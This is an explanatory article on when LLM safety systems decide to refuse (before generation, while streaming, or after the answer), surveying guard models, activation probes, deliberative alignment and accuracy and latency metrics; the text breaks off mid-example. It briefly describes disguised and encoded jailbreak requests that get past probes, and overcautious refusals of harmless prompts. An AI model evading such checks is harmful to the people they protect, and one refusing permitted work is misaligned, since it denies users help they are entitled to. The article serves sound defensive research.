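# Should a Language Model Decide to Refuse Before It Starts Writing?

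## How a request is answered and where a refusal can come in

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to written requests. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and many also add separate filters that can block a request or an answer. The system can refuse after reading the request but before writing the first word of the answer, while writing the answer, or once the answer is complete. If it refuses before writing, the user sees nothing harmful, but the decision has to be based on the request alone, which does not always determine whether the answer will do harm.

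OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same wording could come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project or trying to build explosives. A general explanation of why fireworks ignite easily, and why trained operators handle them, would help the first two people and give the third very little. A detailed technical answer might help all three. Requests like this, which have legitimate uses but whose answers could also help someone do harm, are called dual-use requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, name biology and cybersecurity as fields where they arise, and train models to give partial, safe answers to them.

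An answer can also become harmful when nothing in the request suggests it will. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, turns into instructions for making a pesticide.

### From request to answer

Software first cuts the request into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, a design that *FlowPrefill* (2026) describes as a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the numbers at every position in the text, mixing in information from the positions before it. The recalculated numbers are called activations. They contain information the model has extracted from the request, and they exist before the model writes any of its answer, so some safety tools check them for signs of harm.

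*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in answering a request. During prefill, the model processes the whole request in parallel and produces the first token. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next step, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The model stores some of its activations in a cache so that it does not have to reprocess the request at each step. It reads the entire cache again for every new token, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026).

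A single step does not directly yield a word. It yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, as *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. If P is the request and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of the probabilities at each step:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | P) = p(t₁ | P) × p(t₂ | P, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | P, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

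Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already chosen. An answer that opens with an apology makes a refusal likely to follow, and an answer that opens by agreeing makes help likely to follow. Because the picks are partly random, the same request can also lead to different answers on different occasions. And when the first token appears, the rest of the text does not exist yet, although the activations may already hold information about where it is heading. Lenin and colleagues point out that an opening phrase about how to synthesise a compound can continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. (Some models use a different method, diffusion, and do not write strictly one token after another, an exception that *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) mentions.)

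### Hidden reasoning and the two meanings of "before writing"

Many recent models are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before the answer. In this working text, the model breaks the request down and considers how to respond. It produces the chain of thought token by token, just as it does the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the company bills as output but does not show.

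"Before writing" can mean before the model produces any token, or before it produces the first token the user sees. Between these two points, a model with hidden reasoning may produce thousands of tokens deliberating about the request. In a model without hidden reasoning, the two points are the same, and any decision to refuse before answering has to be made where the request ends and the answer begins.

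Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether four open models decide to refuse before or during their reasoning. For each of 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, each model wrote five separate chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If a model decided before reasoning, the scores should not depend on which chain the answers came from. If the chain instead determined the decision, one chain might lead only to refusals and another only to full compliance, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 across the two chains and zero within each. Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the spread in all four models, though to varying degrees. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain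 was 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

The same researchers then studied two of the models on 32 prompts each where the reasoning clearly drove the outcome. They cut off each chain of thought after successive sentences and let the model continue from there. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one, it often settled after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The researchers deliberately chose prompts with unstable outcomes, so the results are weak evidence of how often reasoning changes the outcome. On many other prompts, the models refused every time, whatever the chain of thought.

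Some choices seem to form earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text, to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. It predicted this with high confidence from activations that precede the answer, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. This result may not carry over to refusal. But it fits with the refusal experiments if a model often favours one choice by the end of the request and its reasoning can still change that choice in borderline cases.

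### The three moments of decision

The table places the three moments on this timeline. The prefix is the part of the answer written so far.

| Moment | What the decision can draw on | What the user has seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-generation check | The request, and the activations the model forms while processing it | Nothing |
| Streaming check | The request and the prefix, again and again as the prefix grows | The prefix, unless the system holds some text back |
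| Finished-answer check | The request and the complete answer | Nothing if the system holds the answer back, all of it if not |

A refusal that a reasoning model reaches in its chain of thought belongs in the first row, since the answer has not begun and the model has only the request to go on. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the second and third rows as partial and full detection. With full detection, as *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains, the operator must either make the user wait for the whole answer or display text that the check has not yet cleared. A streaming check shortens the time that uncleared text is on display but may not eliminate it. How much harmful text gets through depends on how soon the check reacts after the onset, the point in the answer where the content first becomes harmful.

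### Who decides, and what follows

A refusal can come from the model itself, a probe or a guard, and each can act before the answer or during it. The model can refuse because its training has made refusals likely after certain requests. A probe uses the model's activations, which is fast but ties the probe to one particular model, as Kavumba and colleagues note. A guard is a separate classifier that judges the text of requests or answers and can work with any model. Users may not be able to tell these refusals apart, though developers often can. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while a streaming classifier ends the response with a special stop reason.

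The distinction matters for diagnosing mistakes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test in which a guard called Jev screened requests before they reached a language model. The system refused 27 safe prompts from XSTest, a test set that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. The guard refused 24 of them and the model refused three, so retraining the model alone could have fixed at most three of these mistakes.

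When a check flags something, the system must also choose what to do next. Lenin and colleagues' guard only supplies a signal, and the application around it can stop the answer, replace the remainder with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it for review. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats location and action as separate design choices and compares blocking with rewriting. In its system, a second model rewrites the flagged answer, the filter checks the new version once, and the system blocks it if the filter flags it again. A pre-generation check can't use this kind of rewriting because there is no answer yet to rewrite.

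A system can pass the request to another model at either stage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes classifiers that can block a request before Claude Fable responds or after it has started. A less capable Claude model can answer most blocked requests instead, but some, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no substitute. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a streamed answer is blocked partway through and the developer has set up a substitute, the second model continues from the partial text. A user whose request is blocked early may therefore still get an answer, and how much the block hurts a legitimate user depends heavily on how good the substitute is. Many deployed systems combine several of these checks and actions.

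### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a guard judges 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, with these (invented) results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Four common measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Recall is the share of harmful answers that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
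- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Researchers often write it as 71.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the guard flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.

Accuracy would be misleading here, because a guard that never flagged anything would score 90%, close to this guard's 93.5%. Precision and F1 can also be misleading, because they depend on how common harm is. Given 10,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the same guard would still catch 80 but would flag 495 harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate would not change, but precision would fall from 64% to 14%. Test sets often contain far more harm than ordinary traffic, so precision measured on a test set usually overstates a guard's precision in ordinary use.

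Most guards and probes produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. With a lower threshold, the guard in the example might catch 95 harmful answers and flag 180 harmless ones, for a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a guard or probe can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the very low false positive rates that a large service needs.

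None of these figures measures timing. A streaming check counts towards recall even if it fires after the user has read the harmful passage, so Kavumba and colleagues also record whether each intervention was on time, late or missing.

They also don't describe what the user ends up with, so Hu and colleagues use two measures of the whole system. Usefulness is the share of all requests that end with the user seeing a safe, relevant answer, and harmful exposure is the share that end with the user seeing a harmful one. They also report an end-to-end false positive rate, which counts every harmless request that ends in a block, whatever the answer would have contained. That definition suits a company worried about frustrated customers, but it works badly when the answer to a harmless request turns harmful. Blocking the pesticide answer because it had become a recipe would count as a false positive.

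### Measuring delay

Time to first token is the interval between a request's arrival and the first token of output. Agrawal and colleagues include both the time the request waits in the queue and the time the model takes to process it. They distinguish this measure from the time between tokens, which determines how fast the answer appears, and from the time to last token, which covers the whole request. An output rate of about six tokens a second matches typical reading speed.

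A pre-generation check adds to the time to first token unless it runs alongside the model's own processing. A finished-answer check that holds the text back adds a longer delay, because the user sees nothing until the model has written the last token and the check has finished. If a model takes half a second to start and then writes 50 tokens a second, a user can begin reading a streamed 400-token answer after half a second, but holding the text back makes the wait about eight and a half seconds plus the time for the check.

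The first token a reasoning model produces is usually hidden from the user, so the time to first token usually doesn't measure how long the user waits to see a response. OpenAI therefore refers to the "time to first visible token". Anthropic warns developers that when a classifier declines a request before any output and a second model takes over, the time to the first byte of the response includes the declined attempt.

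## The case for deciding before the answer begins

If a model refuses before its first word, the user sees none of the harmful text, whereas a streaming check may let the opening lines through. The system also avoids generating an answer it would then withhold, although this saves computation only on the requests it refuses.

The argument for deciding early is stronger for agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or deleting files. An operator can withhold a paragraph after the model has written it, but can't always restore a deleted file or recall a message. A check before each action would prevent the same harm, so the argument favours refusing at the outset mainly when the request already reveals a harmful purpose.

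The case for deciding before the answer begins depends on how much a system can tell from the request alone. A separate guard can read the request, the model can reason about its rules before answering, or a probe can read the activations the request produces.

### Guards that read the request

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a request guard in two sizes and tests it on seven sets of labelled requests. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had 90.5% recall and 91.8% precision. Lenin and colleagues, who place this guard in front of their own answer guard, put its false positive rate at 4.3%. At those rates, it would miss 95 of every 1,000 harmful requests and flag 43 of every 1,000 harmless ones. A version five times larger did only slightly better, with 92.2% recall and 92.3% precision. Results varied more between test sets than between sizes. Both versions had a perfect F1 score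 on SimpleSafetyTests but scored 83.5 and 84.5 on ToxicChat, where harmless and abusive conversations often use similar wording.

Lenin and colleagues compared guards of the same size on three test sets that label both requests and answers, and found answers harder to classify on all three. This supports early checks, but less than it seems to, because a guard can be right that a request looks harmless without predicting what the answer will contain.

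Most guard models learn their categories of harm in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open models that instead take a written policy as input and reason about whether content breaks it. An operator can change the rules by editing the policy. The reasoning takes time, however, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, for cases where developers lack training examples, and for cases where the quality of the label matters more than speed. Speed matters for a check that delays every answer, so the models are a poor fit for that use.

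### Reasoning about a policy before answering

The model can also do this reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company trained o1 to do so. Engineers started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it prompts and the relevant safety rules, and it wrote a chain of thought that referred to the rules, followed by an answer. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model with access to the rules scored its answers.

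In one published example, a user asked in a simple cipher for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The model decoded the message in its hidden reasoning, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused in one sentence. A filter looking for suspicious words would have found none in the encoded message. OpenAI reports that o1 refused more disguised harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other models of the time.

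Later work on smaller models is less encouraging. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to teach six smaller ones to reason about safety rules, then drew eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Whether the smaller models refused still depended partly on chance, even though they had learned to reason about the rules. The researchers traced the unsafe answers to behaviour left over from before the training. Reasoning about rules can also make a model too cautious. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a single example, in which a model trained this way refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

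Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, go further and argue that the decision should come before any reasoning. The DeepSeek models they tested were much safer with the chain of thought switched off. Their method, PreSafe, first trains a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safe model, which can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. It then uses the classifier's scores as training targets for the reasoning model's activations as it reads the request. Across six models, PreSafe cut the share of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set that the model failed to refuse from 26–67% to 3–7%. A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would get a perfect score on this measure.

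OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning improves the decision about whether to refuse, while Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it makes the decision worse. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI trained o1 to reason about safety rules, while the DeepSeek models had learned to reason mainly about other things. If so, a chain of thought improves the decision only when the model has learned to use it for that purpose.

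### Probes on the request

A probe needs no extra text. It commonly reads the activations at the request's last token, which can carry information from all the text before it. If x is the list of these activations (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta), a linear probe's score is w · x + b, with the weights w and offset b learned in training. Calculating the score takes negligible computation compared with running the model.

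In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained similar probes on three open models, using plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, on those requests wrapped in text meant to disguise them, and on harmless requests from XSTest.

| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Disguised harmful requests flagged | Harmless XSTest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
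| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests but flag even more harmless ones. But Doda located the original harmful request inside 279 of the disguised prompts that the probes had missed. In every one, the probe gave a high score at the harmful words, though the score had dropped by the last token. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt doesn't work, because it flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every disguised one. A statistical model of how the activations change from token to token worked better, flagging 97% to 98% of the disguised requests and 6% to 15% of the XSTest ones. Doda offers it as a diagnostic tool and has not tested it against attackers who adapt to it. Still, the result suggests that some failures of early checks come from reading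 too little of the request.

A high score may also reflect how a request sounds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes with a classifier that used only the prompt's text. On XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second set of prompts, the advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The study also found that probes trained on four base models worked about as well, unchanged, on later models built from them.

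*Prefix Probing* (2025) proposes a way to detect harmful requests without a trained probe. After the model processes the request, the software compares the probability of refusing openings, such as an apology, with that of openings that agree to help. If refusing openings are likely enough, the system treats the request as harmful. The check adds about as much delay as generating one token.

### Predicting what the model will do

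Prefix Probing relies on the model's own inclination to refuse, which researchers can predict and check. In an early attempt, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) trained a classifier to predict from the prompt's text alone which questions ChatGPT would refuse. It was right 75.9% of the time. Their figures imply that always guessing compliance would have been nearly as accurate, at about 69%.

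Activations contain more information. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt, from the 18th of its 32 layers. They then let the model respond in full, noted what it did, and trained a linear probe to predict that behaviour from the activations. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough.

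The probe doesn't have to commit itself on every prompt. It gives each possible behaviour a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence. Ashok and May set a threshold, q, using a separate set of validation prompts for which they already knew the outcome. They chose the lowest q that satisfied

(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ α,

with α set to 0.9. When the probe's confidence on a new prompt reaches q, the system accepts the prediction and skips the answer. Otherwise it defers, and the model responds as usual. If no threshold meets the target, the system defers on everything.

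Suppose there are 100 validation prompts with these (invented) results:

| Confidence at least | Prompts covered | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 84 | 84% |

Of the thresholds listed, 0.80 is the lowest that keeps accuracy at 90% or more. With this threshold, the system immediately refuses a new request if the probe assigns a 0.86 probability to refusal, but lets the model write its answer if that probability is 0.72. Raising α to 0.95 would move the threshold to 0.90 and reduce coverage from 80 prompts to 60, and with α at 0.98 the system would always defer. The 91% accuracy is an average, and the decisions just above the threshold are the least reliable ones the system acts on, since the probe was right on only 16 of 20 prompts between 0.80 and 0.90.

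Ashok and May tested this on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised, after instructing the model to refuse malicious ones. The probe made confident predictions for 83% of the requests, and over 90% of those predictions matched what the model did. The remaining 17% of requests would be left to the model. The explicit instruction may have made refusals easier to predict than in ordinary use. When the task was to predict whether the model would decline a question as unanswerable, the probe made confident predictions for only 44% of questions on one dataset and 15% on another.

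The method is named after conformal prediction, a family of techniques with proven limits on error. The proof assumes that new prompts resemble the validation prompts, but an attacker has an incentive to write ones that don't. It also assumes a different threshold formula from the one the researchers used. In a test where the probe had to predict formatting errors, agreement fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

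The probe's predictions were also slightly less accurate for longer outputs. The correlation between length and accuracy was only −0.06, which is too weak to show that early prediction fails on long answers. The direction is still a concern because harm has the most room to develop late in long answers.

The probe in this experiment predicts what the model will do, whether or not the model is right to do it. If the model fails to recognise a disguised harmful request, a perfect probe will confidently predict compliance. Ashok and May found a similar limit when their probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would get multiple-choice questions wrong. A probe trained on behaviour can therefore save computation by triggering sooner a refusal the model would have made anyway, but it can't correct the model's judgement. The probes that Doda and Tsatsos tested were trained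 on labels of harm, so their predictions can differ from the model's behaviour, but they also raise many false alarms on requests that merely sound dangerous.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, a more recent study of how predictable answers are in general, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used the activations from a request to forecast the average activations of the answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, a linear forecast from the last token accounted for 78% of the variation between prompts, and a neural network that read the whole request accounted for 88%. On prompts chosen for eliciting strange behaviour, the figures fell to 61% and 76%. These results are impressive, but the forecast is of an average over every token in four different answers to the same prompt, and a harmful passage that takes up 5% of one answer would barely change that average.

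### Asking the model to predict its own refusal

A system without access to a model's activations can ask the model whether it will refuse. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. Four models first predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction, and Gondil compared the response with the prediction.

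| Model | Predictions that were right | Accuracy when confidence was 5 | Share of predictions with confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Newer models have replaced all four. Easy cases also raise the average accuracy, since two-thirds of the requests came from the three lowest levels, and the models refused only 0.3% of the time even at level 3, which Gondil labelled borderline. Prediction errors peaked at level 4, "likely harmful", where the models refused 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 20.7% of level 4 requests and 9.0% of level 3 requests. When a model's decision changed between paraphrases, its predictions were right only 56% to 79% of the time.

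Weapons were a difficult topic for all the models. Gondil attributes this to the overlap between legitimate and harmful questions about weapons. GPT-5.2 did even worse on hate speech and fraud.

Gondil separates two sources of error using signal detection theory. Let H be the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and F the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

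d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high d′ means the model distinguishes well between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. A negative c means it leans towards predicting refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 had a d′ of 3.51 and a c of −0.42, which correspond to predicting about 98.5% of its refusals while wrongly predicting refusal for 9% of the requests it answered. Llama distinguished the requests almost as well, with a d′ of 3.29, but it predicted refusal far too often, with a c of −0.86.

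Gondil also reports that almost no request split a model's decisions evenly, and takes this as a sign that real ambiguity is rare. But the design could hardly have produced an even split, because each model gave one response to each of three wordings and so would normally refuse none, one, two or all three.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped to 56.8%. A yes-or-no forecast is much better suited to a model that either refuses or complies than to one that often gives partial help.

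### Deferring when unsure

Supporters of early decisions can make an exception for uncertain requests. Ashok and May's threshold leaves these to the model, and Gondil proposes sending low-confidence predictions to a human reviewer. Both methods work only if more confident predictions are also more accurate. In Gondil's test, Llama's full-confidence predictions were less accurate than its predictions overall, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors had the highest confidence rating.

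A better signal might be how much a model's answers to a request vary. He and Jiralerspong tried to predict this variation before the model wrote its first token. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of their methods ranked ordinary chat prompts by predicted variation, with a correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking. For Google's Gemma 4, the same method did no better than chance, so an operator would have to test it on each model.

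*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defers the decision when it is uncertain. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that a request is harmful and the probability that it is safe. If the two differ by more than a margin δ, the system acts on the larger one. Otherwise, it treats the request as uncertain. With δ at 0.4, for example, it would refuse when the probability of harm exceeded 0.7 and treat anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as uncertain. At each step of answering an uncertain request, the system compares the original model with a version trained to be more cautious, and lets the cautious version take over when they diverge.

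Much of the protection came from this last step. Without it, the success rates of two kinds of disguised request against Llama 3 8B rose from 0.2% and 0% to 16.6% and 21.9%, close to the 17.8% and 23.0% for the model with no defence. The researchers don't fully trust a confident "safe" verdict either, partly because their classifier often misses partial-completion attacks, so the cautious version answers those requests too and treats only a confident "harmful" verdict as final. It makes sense to require confidence before an early refusal, because a later check can still stop a harmful answer but can't undo the refusal of a harmless request.

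## The case for deciding while the answer is being written

A request often leaves open what the answer will contain, and this becomes clearer with each sentence the model writes. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer about poaching that opens by warning that it is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and offers step-by-step guidance for people determined to do it anyway. The request may have looked suspicious from the start, but only the answer shows whether the model stopped at the warning.

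FineHarm, the dataset these researchers built, pairs about 29,000 requests with answers. Of its 18,768 harmful requests, 6,091 have harmless answers, and of its 10,314 harmless requests, 160 have harmful ones. A perfect classifier of requests would therefore block 6,091 harmless answers and let 160 harmful ones through. The researchers used a model without safety restrictions to write some of the harmful answers, so these proportions don't reflect ordinary traffic. Many of the 6,091 harmless answers are probably refusals, and the user loses very little when a refusal is blocked.

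A finished-answer check has more evidence than a streaming check, but it runs only after the model has written everything. A streaming check can act on the first part and withhold the rest. In FineHarm's harmful answers, the harmful words are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end, so stopping a fifth of the way through would keep about four-fifths of them from the reader. Stopping early helps most with instructions, which are of little use without the later steps, and less with an insult or a private address, which can cause harm in one line.

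### Why guards trained on complete answers misjudge prefixes

The simplest streaming check runs an ordinary guard repeatedly as the answer is written. Li and colleagues object that such a guard was trained only on complete answers, so it treats each partial answer as if it were complete. For example, it can misclassify a description of a crime as an endorsement if the condemnation comes in the next sentence.

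Repeated checks add to the problem because an error rate that is negligible for one check can be serious over hundreds. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless prefix in 1,000. If it checks a 400-token answer after every token, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Errors on neighbouring prefixes tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower.

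Li and colleagues measured the effect by training guards of three sizes on complete answers and testing them on prefixes. They compared these guards with their Streaming Content Monitor, which is trained to judge unfinished text. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Parameters | Ordinary guard, complete answers | Ordinary guard, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
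|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

False alarms caused most of the loss. The largest ordinary guard still caught 98.4% of harmful answers when it read prefixes, but it flagged 36.8% of harmless ones, compared with 6.7% when it read complete answers. The researchers had already tuned the stopping rule in its favour. The best setting required ten tokens with scores of at least 0.9, the strictest values they tried, so a stricter rule might have helped. The largest ordinary guard also did worse than the smaller ones on complete answers, so the monitor's lead over it is less impressive.

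*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba's Qwen team with one version for complete answers and another for streaming. On StreamSafe, a test set that includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers, the complete-answer version flagged 45.39% of safe responses at some point, compared with 12.59% for the streaming version. The difference was less than five percentage points on four other test sets, so the problem may be worst in reasoning text.

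Guards trained on complete answers can also react too slowly. When Yu and colleagues added prefixes to their guard's training data, the share of harmful WildGuardTest answers it caught within two sentences rose from 61.27% to 88.73%.

### Learning from labelled words

The Streaming Content Monitor learns from labels on individual words. To produce them, Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence of an answer as harmful or harmless, and kept only the answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label for the whole answer. Within harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not grammatical words such as prepositions.

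The grammatical method is crude, since it marks "email" as harmful in a sentence about hacking. But two methods that sound more precise gave worse results. One marked the tokens to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored model assigned very different probabilities. The other asked a language model to delete words until the answer became harmless. Monitors trained on labels from these two methods reached macro F1 scores of 89.92 and 92.76, compared with 97.91 for the grammatical method. The monitor reads each word in context, so it can learn that "email" matters in some sentences and not in others.

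During training, the monitor has one component that scores each token and another that scores the whole answer. An extra penalty keeps the two consistent. If c_answer is the score for the whole answer and c_token is the highest score of any token in it, the penalty is

−log(1 − c_answer + c_answer × c_token).

Suppose the whole answer scores 0.9 but its highest-scoring token scores only 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If that token scores 0.95 instead, the penalty falls to 0.05. Training therefore pushes the monitor to flag at least one token in any answer that looks harmful as a whole. Without this penalty, the largest monitor's recall on harmful answers fell from 97.2% to 92.4%. The researchers remove the whole-answer component after training because it isn't useful while the answer is still being written.

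The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer support. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens, and it caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%.

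The training and test answers came from the same dataset, so performance on other text may be worse. The 18% figure is also measured from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins. Stopping at that point would be too late to prevent harm that began at 5%, but would require predicting harm that would have begun at 40%.

### Finding the first harmful prefix

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the Qwen team's guard, learns to locate the onset, an approach called boundary detection. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe labelling the onset without asking people to mark individual tokens. Several language models continued each prefix of a harmful answer, and the complete-answer version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the prefix became a candidate for the onset. The team chose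 85% because it matched human judgements well.

Language models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways, so high risk alone was not enough. A larger model also judged each candidate on only the words already written, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. The team gave that token and everything after it the answer's harmful label, and treated everything before it as safe.

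When running, the guard stops an answer only after it flags two tokens in a row. This filters out isolated errors but means waiting for one more token. In the earlier example, with independent errors on one prefix in 1,000, this rule would cut the chance of a false alarm over 400 tokens from 33% to about 0.04%. Real errors cluster, so the benefit is smaller. The Streaming Content Monitor instead keeps a running total, so scattered errors in a long harmless answer can eventually add up to k.

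Zhao and colleagues tested the guard on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard first flagged the answer within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Harm was harder to detect in 569 responses that included reasoning text, where the guard detected it within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

### Forecasting where the answer is heading

Kavumba and colleagues train their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. Instead of asking whether a prefix is already harmful, it estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. If x is the request, y the prefix and z a possible continuation, the quantity it tries to predict is

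V(x, y) = E[O(x, y + z)], with z drawn from q(z | x, y).

Here, O is a judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and q is the probability of each continuation. E denotes the average over all continuations, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the researchers sample M continuations and take the mean:

v = (1/M) × [O(x, y + z₁) + … + O(x, y + z_M)].

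They use 16 continuations, four from each of four models, and the complete-answer version of Qwen3Guard as the judge. Suppose a user asks how phishing emails fool people, and the answer so far reads "A convincing phishing email usually begins with". Some continuations will explain the warning signs, and others will supply a message ready to send. The judge might give these (invented) scores:

| Model writing the continuations | Scores | Mean |
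|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.8 | 0.25 |

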